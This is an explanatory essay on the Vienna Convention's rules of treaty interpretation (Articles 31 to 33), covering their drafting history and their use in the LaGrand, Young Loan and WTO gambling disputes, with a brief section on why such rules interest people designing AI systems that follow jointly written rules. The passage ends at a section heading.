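# The Vienna Convention rules on treaty interpretation, and their use by AI systems that read jointly made rules

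## What Articles 31 to 33 say, and why they are proposed for AI

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Delegations from many countries negotiate a single text, which they often issue in several languages with equal authority. Later a judge, an arbitrator or a ministry official has to decide what a clause means in a situation that the negotiators may never have discussed. By then the negotiators may have retired or died, and each side in the dispute has a reading that suits it. In the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), states agreed on rules for how treaties are made, operate and end. Articles 31 to 33 contain the rules for interpreting treaties.

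Article 31 gives the general rule for interpreting treaties. Article 32 allows further evidence, mainly the records of the negotiation, and Article 33 covers treaties written in more than one language. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of elected legal experts, drafted all three articles. Its 1966 commentary on them is still the best guide to why each phrase was included.

### Article 31: the general rule

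Article 31(1) requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The International Law Commission's commentary, which the United Nations printed for the delegates at Vienna, divides this rule into three principles. The first, good faith, follows from the older rule that states must keep their agreements, since a state can break an agreement by twisting its words as well as by ignoring them. The second is that the parties are presumed to have intended the ordinary meaning of their words. The third is that this meaning can't be determined in the abstract, but depends on the whole treaty and its object and purpose, which courts have often gathered from the preamble.

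The Commission cited a 1922 case in which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that the International Labour Organisation's powers extended to farm workers. The Court warned against deciding such a question on phrases detached from the rest of the treaty, because a detached phrase can have more than one meaning.

Article 31(2) defines the context as the full text, including its preamble and annexes, any agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty, and any instrument that one or more parties made at that time and the others accepted as related to the treaty. A memorandum that one government issues on the day of signature is therefore not part of the context unless the other parties accept it as related to the treaty.

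Article 31(3) adds three things that the interpreter must take into account together with the context:

- any subsequent agreement between the parties about the treaty's interpretation or application;
- any subsequent practice in applying the treaty that establishes the parties' agreement about its meaning;
- any relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties, a requirement that lawyers call systemic integration.

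The Commission regarded a later agreement on meaning as an authentic interpretation that a reader must treat as part of the treaty. The value of later practice varies with how far it shows a common understanding. In the Corfu Channel case, between the United Kingdom and Albania, the International Court relied on the two states' later conduct to conclude that they had not meant to prevent the Court from fixing the amount of compensation. The 1964 draft referred to the understanding of "all the parties". The Commission removed "all" in 1966 but said that the rule had not changed. Not every party had to take part in the practice, as long as those that did not take part accepted it.

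The clause on other rules of law was harder to settle. In 1964 the Commission had tied it to the law in force when the parties concluded the treaty. Some members objected that this ignored later developments in the law, some governments criticised it on other grounds, and the Commission removed the reference to time. It thought a reader applying a term in good faith would normally see whether the parties meant its meaning to stay fixed or to change with the law. That may be true of many terms, but the article contains no test for the others.

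Under Article 31(4), an interpreter must give a term a special meaning if someone establishes that the parties intended it. The Commission illustrated this with the dispute between Denmark and Norway over eastern Greenland, which the Permanent Court decided in 1933. The Court took the ordinary meaning of "Greenland" to be the whole island, as shown on maps, and put the burden of proof on whichever state claimed that the word meant something else. Several members of the Commission doubted that the paragraph was needed, since a technical sense is usually clear from the context. The Commission kept it largely because it makes clear who has to prove a special meaning.

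### Article 32: what the negotiating records are for

Lawyers call the records of a treaty's negotiation and drafting its preparatory work, or *travaux préparatoires*. Article 32 classes these records and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty as supplementary means of interpretation, which an interpreter may use in two ways.

Under Article 32, an interpreter may use supplementary means, such as a treaty's preparatory work, to confirm a meaning already reached under Article 31. Article 32 sets no conditions on this use. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice read a convention on women's night work according to the natural sense of its words, then noted that the preparatory work supported the same conclusion.

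The other use is to determine the meaning, which is allowed only when interpretation under Article 31 leaves the meaning ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a result that is manifestly absurd or unreasonable. The Commission wanted to keep the absurdity exception narrow, and noted that courts had rarely relied on it. A broad exception would let readers set aside the ordinary meaning by calling any unwelcome result absurd.

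The Commission declined to define preparatory work because it thought a definition might exclude relevant evidence. It also declined to rule out using preparatory work when a state in the dispute had not taken part in the negotiations. In 1929 the Permanent Court had refused to look at the records of the Versailles conference because three of the states before it had not attended. The Commission doubted that this refusal reflected actual practice, and reasoned that a state can ask to see the records before it accedes to a treaty. But its commentary also describes such records as in many cases "incomplete or misleading".

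### Article 33: several languages, one treaty

An authentic text is a language version that the parties have agreed is authoritative, rather than a translation. Under Article 33(1), when the parties have authenticated a treaty in two or more languages, each version has equal authority, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that a particular one prevails if the versions diverge. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* records that Japan and Ethiopia concluded a treaty of friendship in 1957 in Japanese, Amharic and French, and made the French text decisive. There was no settled rule on when to apply a prevailing text. Some tribunals had gone straight to it, while others had compared the versions first. The Commission left the answer to the intentions behind each treaty.

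Under Article 33(2), a version in a language other than those in which the treaty was authenticated is an authentic text only if the treaty so provides or the parties so agree. The Italian version of Italy's peace treaty after the Second World War was "official" but not authentic, because the treaty made only the French, English and Russian texts authentic.

Article 33(3) presumes that the terms of a treaty have the same meaning in each authentic text. The International Law Commission stressed that a treaty in five languages is still one treaty, with one set of terms and one common intention. An interpreter who notices a discrepancy therefore cannot simply choose the version that reads better, but must first apply Articles 31 and 32. The other versions may help with this, since a term that is obscure in English may be clear in French.

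Article 33(4) applies when a comparison of the authentic texts discloses a difference of meaning that Articles 31 and 32 do not remove, and no text prevails. The interpreter must then adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, having regard to the treaty's object and purpose. The Commission's draft had required only a meaning that reconciled the texts as far as possible. The conference later added the reference to object and purpose, which guides the interpreter when the texts can be reconciled in more than one way.

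The Commission rejected three simpler tie-breakers as general rules: favouring the clearest text, favouring the text in the language the negotiators had worked in, and always preferring the narrower reading. The Permanent Court had chosen a narrower reading in 1924, in a case about concessions in British-administered Palestine, but the Commission thought this was right for that treaty and did not justify a presumption about others.

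### How the drafters arrived at two articles

The International Law Commission had the law of treaties on its agenda from its first session in 1949. Its summary of the work, *Law of treaties*, lists four successive special rapporteurs, the members who prepare drafts for the others to debate. The last of them, the Oxford professor Humphrey Waldock, was the first to take on interpretation directly. An old disagreement lay behind the technical discussion. Some lawyers held that an interpreter should establish what the parties wanted and treat the text as one piece of evidence. Others held that an interpreter should interpret the text itself, and that a judge who looks for intentions behind it will end up supplying his own.

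*The Travaux of Travaux*, a 2013 study by the law professor Julian Davis Mortenson, uses published and archival records to reconstruct how the Commission dealt with this. The decisive exchange took place in July 1964. Waldock believed that his colleagues wanted preparatory work kept out unless the text was ambiguous or absurd, so he brought back a draft that no longer allowed its use for confirmation. Mustafa Yasseen, the Iraqi member, objected that clarity is relative and that a text "could not be deemed clear until its entire dossier had been studied". Waldock gave way almost at once, conceding that states and tribunals consulted the records whenever they saw fit, even if they later pretended otherwise. The Commission restored confirmation by 13 votes to none, with two abstentions. José María Ruda of Argentina, the only member to put an objection on the record, had argued that a clear conclusion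 needs no confirmation.

In its final draft of 1966, the Commission kept the two articles separate but denied that either set out a hierarchy. It gave what is now Article 31 a title in the singular, "General rule of interpretation", and described its application as a "single combined operation". Waldock compared this to throwing every element present in the case into a crucible, where their interaction produces the meaning. The elements had to be listed in some order, and the Commission said that logic had dictated the order and that it implied no ranking.

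The United States opposed the draft at the Vienna Conference of 1968. Its delegate on this subject, Myres McDougal, was a leading figure of the New Haven School, which saw interpretation as a search for the parties' broad purposes under present conditions, with some regard for the needs of public order. McDougal attacked the draft as rigid and hierarchical. His amendment would have merged the two articles into one list of factors, including preparatory work and ordinary meaning, with no fixed weight for any factor. Several delegations at first accepted his description of the draft. Ian Sinclair, for the United Kingdom, then replied that interpretation begins by elucidating the text, and that the draft left ample room for using preparatory work to do so. The conference's Committee of the Whole rejected the amendment by 66 votes to 8, with 10 abstentions.

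At the second session, in 1969, Poland suggested deleting the reference to confirmation after all, but withdrew the idea when others objected. The delegates adopted Article 31 by 97 votes to none, and then Article 32 by 101 to none. The conference had also faced a small instance of the problem that Article 33 addresses, when its drafting committee changed "understanding" to "agreement" in the English version of the clause on subsequent practice to match the French, Russian and Spanish.

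### Mortenson on preparatory work

For decades many commentators have read the 1968 vote as a rejection of drafting history. On their view, an interpreter who finds the text fairly clear and the result tolerable should stop there. Georges Abi-Saab, a former member of the World Trade Organization's appeal body, described the articles as a sequence of steps that the interpreter must exhaust one at a time, ending with the negotiating records. Mortenson thinks this misreads the history. He argues that the delegates rejected McDougal's purpose in using the records, which was to let judges rebuild a treaty around what they took to be good policy. They did not object to using the same records to find out what the words meant. They did this themselves throughout the conference, for instance when they used the drafting history of the UN Charter to argue about whether "force" includes economic pressure.

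Mortenson's reading gives an interpreter four routes to the preparatory work: ambiguity, absurdity, special meaning under Article 31(4), and confirmation. The last two have no threshold, so the records are open in every case. When the records fail to confirm the apparent meaning, Mortenson sees three possibilities. They may expose an ambiguity the reader had missed, prove that the parties intended a special meaning, or show that the apparent meaning is absurd given what the parties were trying to do. In each case the interpreter returns to one of the other routes, and the records then help to decide the meaning.

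The 1964 vote is strong support for the view that lawyers may consult a treaty's negotiating records, and in practice they do. The treaty scholar Jan Klabbers, whom Mortenson quotes, could not think of a serious lawyer who would not at least look. It is less certain whether the records may then override a reading that seemed clear. Waldock told the Vienna delegates that the Commission had considered the verb "verify" but chose "confirm", because "verify" would have come close to bringing the records into the first stage of interpretation. Two years earlier he had warned against letting a party use them to dispute a result properly reached under Article 31. Mortenson takes the warning to be aimed at McDougal's method, which fits the rest of what Waldock said, but the wording is broader. In favour of letting the records override a clear reading, the Portuguese delegate pointed out in 1968 that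 good faith would oblige an interpreter to take account of a different meaning found while trying to confirm the first. Mortenson does not claim to have settled the legal question. He allows that a consistent contrary practice since 1969 might matter, if interpreters actually follow it and don't only profess it.

### The standing of the rules

The Convention entered into force on 27 January 1980, and the United Nations counted 119 parties to it as of May 2026. Many states are not parties, including France and Norway, which never signed, and the United States, which signed but has not ratified. The Convention also does not apply by its own force to treaties that states concluded before it bound them.

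In practice neither gap matters much for interpretation, because courts and governments treat Articles 31 to 33 as a statement of customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law, whether or not they have signed anything. The United States lost the vote in Vienna but accepts much of the Convention as custom. In 1994 the International Court applied Article 31 as custom in the border dispute between Libya and Chad, which depended on a treaty of 1955. According to the jurist Santiago Torres Bernárdez, whom Mortenson cites, the Court first discussed Articles 31 and 32 explicitly only in 1991. Mortenson suspects that the judges did much to spread the view he disputes by continuing to repeat their older, more restrictive statements about preparatory work.

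### The rules as a procedure

Set out as steps, the three articles come to this:

1. Find out which language versions are authentic, and whether the treaty or the parties make one of them prevail (Article 33(1) and (2)).
2. Read the disputed term in good faith and in its ordinary meaning, within the context of the whole treaty and in the light of its object and purpose, presuming that it means the same in every authentic text (Articles 31(1), 31(2) and 33(3)).
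3. Take into account what the parties later agreed about the meaning, in terms or through their practice, and any other rules of international law that apply between them (Article 31(3)).
4. Adopt a special meaning if the party relying on it proves that the parties intended it (Article 31(4)).
5. Consult the preparatory work and the circumstances of conclusion, if useful, to confirm the result. Let them determine the meaning only where steps 2 to 4 leave it ambiguous or obscure, or make it manifestly absurd or unreasonable (Article 32).
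6. If the authentic texts still differ and none prevails, adopt the meaning that best reconciles them, having regard to the object and purpose (Article 33(4)).

The steps are numbered for convenience. Steps 2 to 4 make up the Commission's single operation, and an interpreter may repeat them several times before reaching a settled view of the elements. On Mortenson's account, the interpreter may also return to them from step 5.

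### Why the rules come up for AI

Some AI systems also work under written rules. A developer may train a system on a document of principles, or include the document in its instructions, and the system then has to apply broad phrases to requests the drafters did not foresee. Usually one company writes the document and can amend a phrase that turns out badly. Under some proposals, the rules would have several authors. For example, AI agents acting for a state would obey treaties the state has designated, or a developer would draw up its rulebook from public contributions. No single author could then settle the meaning of a doubtful phrase, and the authors might not share a language. Treaty interpreters have long worked under these conditions, so people who want AI systems to follow jointly written rules have turned to Articles 31 to 33.

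## Two language versions that disagree: LaGrand and the Young Loan arbitration

In the 1964 commentary to his first draft of the rules that became Article 33, Waldock admitted that few treaties written in several languages are free of discrepancies. He blamed differences between the languages, negotiators who had never fully agreed, lack of time to compare the texts, and poor drafting. *The interpretation of multilingual tax treaties* (Arginelli, 2013) traces the later history of that draft. The later changes kept Waldock's main instruction that an interpreter must make every effort to reconcile the texts before preferring one of them. In the two disputes below, judges and arbitrators tried to follow that instruction when the texts did not match.

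### The order of 3 March 1999

Karl and Walter LaGrand were German citizens who had lived in the United States since early childhood. In January 1982 police arrested them after an attempted bank robbery in Arizona that left the bank's manager dead and another employee badly injured. An Arizona court convicted both brothers of murder and sentenced them to death. Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, a 1963 treaty separate from the one on the law of treaties, officials who arrest a foreigner must tell him without delay that he may contact his consulate, but nobody told the LaGrands. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America) (Merits)* (2001), the German consulate heard of the case only in 1992, from the brothers, who had learnt of their rights elsewhere. By then American procedural rules barred them from challenging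 their convictions on this ground.

Arizona executed Karl LaGrand on 24 February 1999. On 2 March, the day before Walter's execution date, Germany sued the United States in the International Court and asked for provisional measures, which are interim orders to protect the parties' rights until the Court decides the case. The Court made its order the next day, stating that the United States "should take all measures at its disposal" to ensure that Arizona did not execute Walter before the final decision.

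The State Department sent the order to the governor of Arizona without comment. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the United States Supreme Court, told that court in a letter that such an order was not binding. The Supreme Court refused to postpone the execution. Arizona's clemency board had recommended a temporary stay, but the governor let the execution go ahead, and Walter LaGrand died the same day.

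Germany continued the case, claiming among other things that the United States had breached the order itself. Neither the International Court nor its predecessor had ever had to decide whether such orders are binding. The answer depended on Article 41 of the Court's Statute, the treaty that sets out its powers.

### How the Court read Article 41

In the French text of Article 41, the Court has the power to "indiquer" which measures "doivent être prises" (must be taken). In the English text, it may "indicate" measures which "ought to be taken", and it then notifies the parties and the Security Council of "the measures suggested". The United States relied on the English text, arguing that to indicate is not to order, that "ought" is weaker than "must" or "shall", and that nobody has a duty to follow a suggestion.

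In *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (2001), the International Court of Justice began with the general rule in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which it applied as customary law because the Court's Statute is older than the Convention. It found the French "indiquer" neutral on whether the measures are mandatory, but "doivent être prises" imperative. It added that one might read the English words as equivalents of "order" and "must", because the French text had been the original in 1920, but it did not rely on this possible argument.

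The Court next noted that the Statute is an integral part of the United Nations Charter, whose French and English texts are equally authentic. Neither document contains a rule for divergences between the texts. The Court therefore turned to the rule on reconciling texts in Article 33(4), and held that this paragraph too reflects custom. Two years earlier, in a dispute between Botswana and Namibia, it had referred to Article 33 without saying that it reflected custom.

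The Court then considered purpose and context. The Statute exists so that the Court can settle disputes between states by binding decisions, and Article 41 is meant to stop the parties from frustrating this function by destroying the rights in dispute before judgment. The Court concluded from this that the measures it has the power to indicate are binding. It found support in a principle the Permanent Court had stated in 1939, that parties to a case must do nothing to prejudice the execution of the decision or to aggravate the dispute.

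Only after this did the Court look at the drafting record, and it said that it did not need the record to determine the meaning. A committee of jurists appointed by the League of Nations drafted the original Statute in 1920. Its preliminary draft contained nothing on provisional measures until Raul Fernandes, a Brazilian member, proposed a clause modelled on a 1914 treaty between the United States and Sweden. The wording then changed in both languages:

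| Stage in 1920 | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandes's proposal | the Court may "ordonner" measures | the Court may "order" measures |
| Drafting committee | power to "indiquer" measures that "doivent être prises"; notice of "cette suggestion" | power to "suggest" measures that "should be taken"; notice of "the measures suggested" |
| Committee of Jurists | "cette suggestion" becomes "l'indication" | no change |
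| League Assembly sub-committee | "indiquer" stays, though Fernandes again proposes "ordonner" | "suggest" becomes "indicate", "should" becomes "ought to"; "the measures suggested" stays |

The chairman of the sub-committee defended keeping "indiquer" on the ground that the Court had no means of enforcing its decisions. The clause passed into the present Statute in 1945 without discussion. The International Court of Justice reasoned that a decision can be binding even if the Court has no means of enforcing it, so the record did not exclude its conclusion.

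Finally, the Court checked Article 94 of the Charter, under which each member undertakes to comply with "the decision" of the Court. If that word covers interim orders, Article 94 would confirm that they bind, and if it covers only final judgments, Article 94 would leave the question to Article 41. No source of interpretation contradicted the conclusion, and the Court held that its orders on provisional measures are binding.

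By thirteen votes to two, the Court found that the United States had breached the order. The order required the federal government to do more than forward a document, though it did not require the government to succeed in stopping the execution. The Court thought that even in the few hours available, the government could have asked the governor for a temporary stay. It acknowledged that its case law had not settled the question in 1999. If Germany had asked for compensation, the Court would have weighed this and the time pressure caused by Germany's late filing.

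### Whether the Court reconciled the texts

The Court's result is easier to defend than its reasoning. Article 33(4) is a last step, so an interpreter should try the drafting record first. The Court applied Article 33(4) as soon as it found the texts out of harmony, and turned to the record afterwards. If the judges had consulted the 1920 minutes while the texts were still ambiguous, the minutes could have determined the meaning. Because the judges had already settled the meaning, the minutes only had to be compatible with it.

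The record passes that test, but as evidence of what the drafters wanted, it is a good deal more favourable to the United States. They twice considered the word "order" and rejected it both times. The first English version translated "indiquer" as "suggest", and for a time the French text also called the measure a suggestion. The chairman's remark about enforcement can support either side. He may have thought that the orders would bind but that a milder verb would save the Court embarrassment when a state ignored one. He may equally have thought that a court without means of enforcement should not give interim orders at all. The Court was right to distinguish binding force from enforcement, since its final judgments bind although it cannot enforce them, but that distinction does not show which view he held.

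The judges' use of purpose is also open to objection. Purpose is supposed to guide how the two texts are reconciled, but in the decisive passage the judges did not compare the texts at all. They asked which reading would better serve a court that settles disputes by binding decisions, and only one answer to that question was likely.

Germany relied on the principle of effectiveness, the preference for a reading that gives a provision its proper effect over one that leaves it without effect. The United States replied that the sensitivities of states, "and not abstract logic", had shaped the Court's founding documents. A state might promise to obey a final judgment given after full argument and still refuse to be bound by an interim order made within a day of the request. If so, the limit on the Court's power is part of what the states agreed, and a reader who removes it by appeal to the Statute's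 purpose changes the agreement. The Court did not answer this argument directly. A direct answer would have helped, because the Court was ruling on the extent of its own powers.

Even so, a comparison of the words alone slightly favours the Court's result. "Indicate" and "indiquer" fit either reading, and "ought to" can express a duty. "Suggested" does not fit a binding order, but it looks like a leftover, because the drafters removed the matching French phrase, and when the sub-committee later aligned the English first paragraph with the French, it left the second unchanged. A reader who denies that the orders bind has to weaken "doivent être prises" instead. That is possible, since one can point out what must be done without commanding it, but it is a less natural reading. The Court would have had a real reconciliation if it had added purpose to this comparison. The reconciliation would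 have been more complete if the judges had also looked at the Chinese, Russian and Spanish texts, which the Charter makes equally authentic.

### "The least depreciated currency"

The Young Loan arbitration was about money, and the treaty's purpose was much less help. In 1930 Germany issued an international loan to raise cash for its reparations after the First World War. The loan was named after the Young Plan, the reparations settlement of the time. It was worth 300 million dollars and came in nine tranches, or portions, in different national currencies. Each tranche had a gold clause, which tied the bonds' value to gold to protect holders against a fall in the currency. The National Socialist government stopped payments in 1934.

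In 1953 West Germany and its creditors settled the country's foreign debts in an agreement signed in London. By then gold clauses faced serious legal objections in both West Germany and the United States, so the negotiators wrote a new safeguard. If the exchange rate of any currency of issue changed by 5 per cent or more from its level on 1 August 1952, each tranche would still be paid in its own currency, but the amount would be based on the currency that had lost the least value.

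In the English text this is "the least depreciated currency" and in the French "la devise la moins dépréciée". The German text has "Währung mit der geringsten Abwertung", the currency with the smallest devaluation. All three texts are authentic. Hahn, who had pleaded Germany's side of the case, explains the difference with Braun and colleagues in *Die Wertsicherung der Young-Anleihe* (1984). "Abwertung" ordinarily means a formal act by which a government lowers the official value of its currency against others. "Depreciation" and "dépréciation" cover any loss of value, including from inflation.

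The parties noticed the discrepancy soon after concluding the agreement but could not agree on how to resolve it. It began to matter financially when West Germany revalued the mark, raising its official rate, in 1961 and again in 1969. Suppose an investor is owed 100 dollars, and the mark rises by 10 per cent against the dollar while no government devalues. Under the German wording, the investor receives 100 dollars, because no currency has undergone an "Abwertung". Under the English and French wording, the dollar has lost value against the mark, which is now the least depreciated currency. The 100 dollars are converted into marks at the 1952 rate and back into dollars at the new rate, so the investor receives 110.

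Belgium, France, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States brought proceedings against West Germany in May 1971. The Netherlands and Sweden, in whose currencies Germany had also issued tranches, did not join. *Value maintenance in the Young Loan Arbitration*, a 1983 article sympathetic to Germany's position, suggests their absence may mean that the claim had not convinced every creditor government. Hahn and colleagues add that Germans had bought back many of the foreign bonds cheaply after the default of 1934, so the five governments were probably suing for the benefit of German investors, perhaps without knowing it.

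The case took almost ten years. The London agreement had created its own tribunal, the Arbitral Tribunal for the Agreement on German External Debts, which had to apply the "generally accepted rules of international law". In its award of May 1980, *The Kingdom of Belgium, the French Republic, The Swiss Confederation* (1980), the tribunal treated Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention as a codification of custom and accepted a duty to reconcile the three texts. It decided for Germany by four votes to three, holding that only a formal devaluation of a currency of issue triggered the adjustment and that a rise in the mark did not.

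One of the four arbitrators in the majority wrote separately because he disagreed with part of the reasoning. The three dissenters reached the opposite result, in an opinion longer than the majority's reasons. They had good arguments. Two of the three texts use the wider word. All three make the adjustment depend on a change in exchange rates without specifying its direction, and a revaluation is a change just as a devaluation is. An investor who wants protection against losing out to a stronger currency has no reason to care which government changed its exchange rate. In the volume by Hahn and colleagues, the French monetary lawyer Dominique Carreau argued that the majority had misapplied the concepts of devaluation and depreciation. Eliyahu Hirschberg, another contributor, also criticised the award and favoured a wide reading of clauses that protect the value of a debt.

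In support of the majority, a formal devaluation is a kind of depreciation, so the English and French words can describe the cases that the German text covers. The German word cannot easily describe a currency that has lost value relative to others without being formally devalued, so only the narrow reading fits all three texts. *Value maintenance in the Young Loan Arbitration* (1983) cites a French-Italian commission which held in 1952 that a disputed expression must have a sense common to all the signatories. But this reconciliation disadvantaged the creditors. "Depreciated" had a wide meaning rather than an obscure one, and the majority narrowed it to match the German text. The International Law Commission had refused to make the narrower reading a general presumption, so whether the majority was justified had to depend on this particular agreement.

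The purpose of the London agreement could not settle the Young Loan dispute in the way the Statute's purpose had seemed to settle LaGrand. The parties described the agreement's terms in its first article as reasonable in view of Germany's general situation and equitable to the interests concerned. A debt settlement is meant both to protect creditors and to limit what the debtor has to pay, so each side could claim to be defending the agreement's purpose.

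The majority's reading also had limited future use, because it presupposed official exchange rates, which governments change by decree. The Bretton Woods system of official rates had collapsed during the 1970s, and currencies now rose and fell on the market without any formal act. The five governments had not asked how the clause would work under floating rates, so the tribunal left the question open.

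### Whether the drafting language has priority

The conference papers and drafts of the London agreement were almost exclusively in English, and the German and French versions were in substance translations. Before the Vienna Convention, interpreters had sometimes resolved doubts by relying on the text in which the negotiators had worked. If the tribunal had done so, the creditors would probably have won. The majority refused because the parties had made all three texts equally authoritative, and deferring to the original whenever the texts differed would have given the translations authority only where they agreed with it. The Austrian lawyer Ignaz Seidl-Hohenveldern, who wrote a commentary on the award, still saw merit in the older practice.

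Although the tribunal refused to let English prevail automatically, it still considered the English drafts. It regarded successive drafts of the clause as important evidence of what the final wording meant. It also considered whether it could use the records of a discussion that one of the states had not attended, and stressed that the same records should not be admissible against some parties and inadmissible against others. Drafts are preparatory work, so the negotiating language can influence the result as evidence under Article 32. The interpreter must weigh that evidence in each case, and a clear indication from the context or later practice can outweigh it.

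LaGrand supports treating it this way. The French original did not decide the case, but the drafting history best explains why the English text contains the word "suggested". Shelton (1997), in *Reconcilable Differences*, goes further, proposing that tribunals consult the negotiating text more often when versions differ. This has some merit where the difference is a translator's slip, but it is harder to accept where a government has relied on its own version. In the Young Loan arbitration, the creditor governments had accepted a German text containing the word "Abwertung", and could have objected to it in 1953.

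### Authentic versions that no negotiator read

In the London negotiations each side could read the other's languages or had colleagues who could, but this is not always the case. Crevon and Legum (2022), two lawyers who work on investment disputes, describe the investment treaty that Mexico and Slovakia concluded in 2007. The delegations negotiated in English, and neither included anyone who spoke the other's language. The treaty nevertheless has authentic Spanish and Slovak versions, which under Article 33 have the same authority as the English. No one in the negotiating room could have checked both of them, and their finer shades of meaning come from translators who were not there and did not know what the delegates had said. At first it is hard to see why an arbitrator should give these versions any weight.

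Crevon and Legum still think that Article 33 is right. They argue first that the parties to a treaty are the states, not the members of their delegations. Articles 31 and 32 already give the adopted text priority over the history of its negotiation, so it would be odd for Article 33 to give the negotiators' language a special place. They also argue that after the negotiations a treaty usually needs approval from legislators and officials, who mostly read it in their own language. The Mexican Senate considered and approved the Spanish version, and there is no reason to suppose that Slovak legislators looked at anything but the Slovak one. The version in a state's own language is probably the best evidence of what that state thought it was accepting.

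This is a good reason not to let the English text prevail. It would be strange, especially in a small country, if parliament's consent applied to a document that most members could not read. But legislators sometimes see the other language versions too. When the West German government submitted the London debt agreement to parliament in 1953, the bill printed by the Bundestag included the German, English and French texts, with a note that the foreign versions were as authoritative as the German. The deputies had therefore been told that the English word "depreciated" was as authoritative as the German "Abwertung".

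The second reply has another consequence, which Crevon and Legum do not draw. If the Spanish version records what Mexico accepted and the Slovak version records what Slovakia accepted, then where the two diverge, neither parliament approved the other's meaning. Article 33(3) still presumes that the terms mean the same in every version, but very little supports that presumption here. The English text is the only one that people on both sides had read, so an arbitrator has good reason to consult it closely before trying to reconcile the other two.

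Shelton argues that where a difference between versions was intentional and reflects real disagreement, a tribunal need not search for a common meaning and may leave the parties without a common obligation. This argument would not apply to a translator's mistake in the Mexican-Slovak treaty, since both delegations had agreed on the English wording. It is stronger where the versions record different agreements, as the Māori and English texts of New Zealand's Treaty of Waitangi arguably do.

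## Which documents count: the WTO gambling dispute

The tribunals in LaGrand and the Young Loan arbitration compared authentic texts in different languages. In Antigua and Barbuda's case against the United States over online gambling, the disputed words were authentic only in English, and much of the argument was about which other documents an interpreter may consult. World Trade Organization (WTO) adjudicators had to decide whether the United States had unintentionally opened its market to foreign gambling companies.

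### The disputed entry

Jay Cohen, the American founder of a betting company called the World Sports Exchange, sold gambling services from Antigua to customers in the United States. In 2000 an American court sentenced him to 21 months in jail under the Wire Act of 1961. Only states can bring cases in the WTO. According to Pauwelyn (2004), *WTO Condemnation of U.S. Ban on Internet Gambling*, Cohen lost in the American courts and then obtained the support of the Antiguan government, which brought the case.

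Antigua relied on the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a treaty from the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that created the WTO. Each state attaches a schedule to the treaty, a table of the sectors in which it accepts specific obligations. It must give foreign suppliers access to its market only in those sectors. Each row covers a sector, such as libraries or news agencies, and the columns contain any limits the state wants to keep. There is a separate line for each of four ways of supplying a service: across the border, to a customer who travels abroad, through a branch in the customer's country, and through staff who travel there. "None" means that the state keeps no limits, and "Unbound" means that it makes no commitment.

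Section 10 of the American schedule deals with recreational, cultural and sporting services. Subsector 10.D is "Other recreational services (except sporting)", and the entry for supply across the border is "None", meaning no limits. The schedule does not mention gambling. If gambling was one of the "other recreational services", the United States had promised to let Antiguan companies take bets from Americans online, but if it was "sporting", the United States had made no such promise.

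The United States also argued, as a fallback, that gambling belonged in the residual subsector 10.E ("Other"), where it had made no commitment. This was hard to reconcile with its main argument. Both sides accepted that a service can fall in only one subsector, since otherwise a state might make a full commitment on a service in one row and none on the same service in another.

### The panel's dictionaries

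A WTO dispute goes first to a panel, and either side may appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body. The panel began with the ordinary meaning of "sporting" and collected thirteen dictionary definitions. All of them connected the word with sports, and some also with gambling or betting. Several of those that mentioned gambling or betting confined that sense mainly to the phrase "a sporting man", marked it as pejorative, or limited it to bets on sports. According to a summary by NCCU, a Taiwanese university, the panel thought that in such uses the word describes a person interested in gambling, not the activity. The panel added that the corresponding French and Spanish words do not cover gambling, and concluded that the ordinary meaning of "sporting" does not include it.

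The panel still had to place gambling elsewhere in the schedule. It thought gambling had the character of recreation but also of entertainment, which has its own subsector, and dictionary definitions did not separate the two. According to a study of the ruling by Japan's trade ministry, METI (2004), the panel then saw no way to decide except by context and purpose.

The United States appealed. In *United States – Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* (2005), the WTO's Appellate Body had three reservations about the panel's treatment of "sporting". First, the panel had equated ordinary meaning with dictionary definitions too mechanically. Dictionaries usually aim to list every meaning of a word, so they can't show by themselves which one a particular document uses. Second, the panel's own survey had shown that "sporting" can mean gambling in some contexts,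 so the panel should have kept both meanings open and asked which one the schedule used. Third, the panel had not explained why the French and Spanish words mattered when a cover note made the American schedule "authentic in English only". Translations might still help to show how other delegations understood the entry, but the panel did not make that argument.

Not all the dictionary definitions favored Antigua. Pauwelyn thought that "sporting" in American English could, with some imagination, include gambling, or at least betting on sports, and noted that some of the panel's definitions even extended to prostitution. Ortino's critique, *Treaty Interpretation and the WTO Appellate Body Report in US – Gambling* (2006), opens with the Scrabble rule that players should agree on a dictionary before the game begins. The WTO's members had not agreed on an English dictionary, but they did have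 a similar reference for services, and the rest of the case was about how far they had agreed on it.

### W/120 and the Scheduling Guidelines

The Secretariat of the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, wrote both disputed papers. In July 1991 it circulated the "Services Sectoral Classification List" (document W/120), a table that divides services into broad sectors and more than 150 subsectors. Nearly every subsector is listed with a code from the Central Product Classification (CPC), a detailed United Nations catalogue of goods and services designed mainly for comparing statistics between countries. Every service has exactly one place in the catalogue.

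In September 1993 the Secretariat circulated the Scheduling Guidelines, an explanatory note that the negotiators had requested. Under the Guidelines, a state should in general take its sectors from W/120 and use the CPC or another recognised classification if it needed finer categories. A state that preferred its own categories should indicate the corresponding CPC codes. If it could not, it should define its categories in enough detail to avoid ambiguity.

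The American schedule follows the structure of W/120 and most of its wording, but has no CPC codes, although a large majority of members put them in theirs. The documents fit together as follows:

| Document | Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| American schedule, 10.D | "Other recreational services (except sporting)" | disputed |
| W/120, 10.D | "Sporting and other recreational services" | CPC group 964 |
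| CPC class 9641 | "Sporting services" | promoting and organising sports events, running sports facilities, other sporting services |
| CPC class 9649 | "Other recreational services" | recreation parks and beaches, gambling and betting (code 96492), other services |

If an interpreter may read these documents together, it is easy to see that the American entry covers gambling. The entry starts from group 964 and excludes sporting services (class 9641), which leaves class 9649, where gambling is classified. The difficult legal question was on what basis an interpreter may read the documents together.

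### When a negotiating paper becomes context

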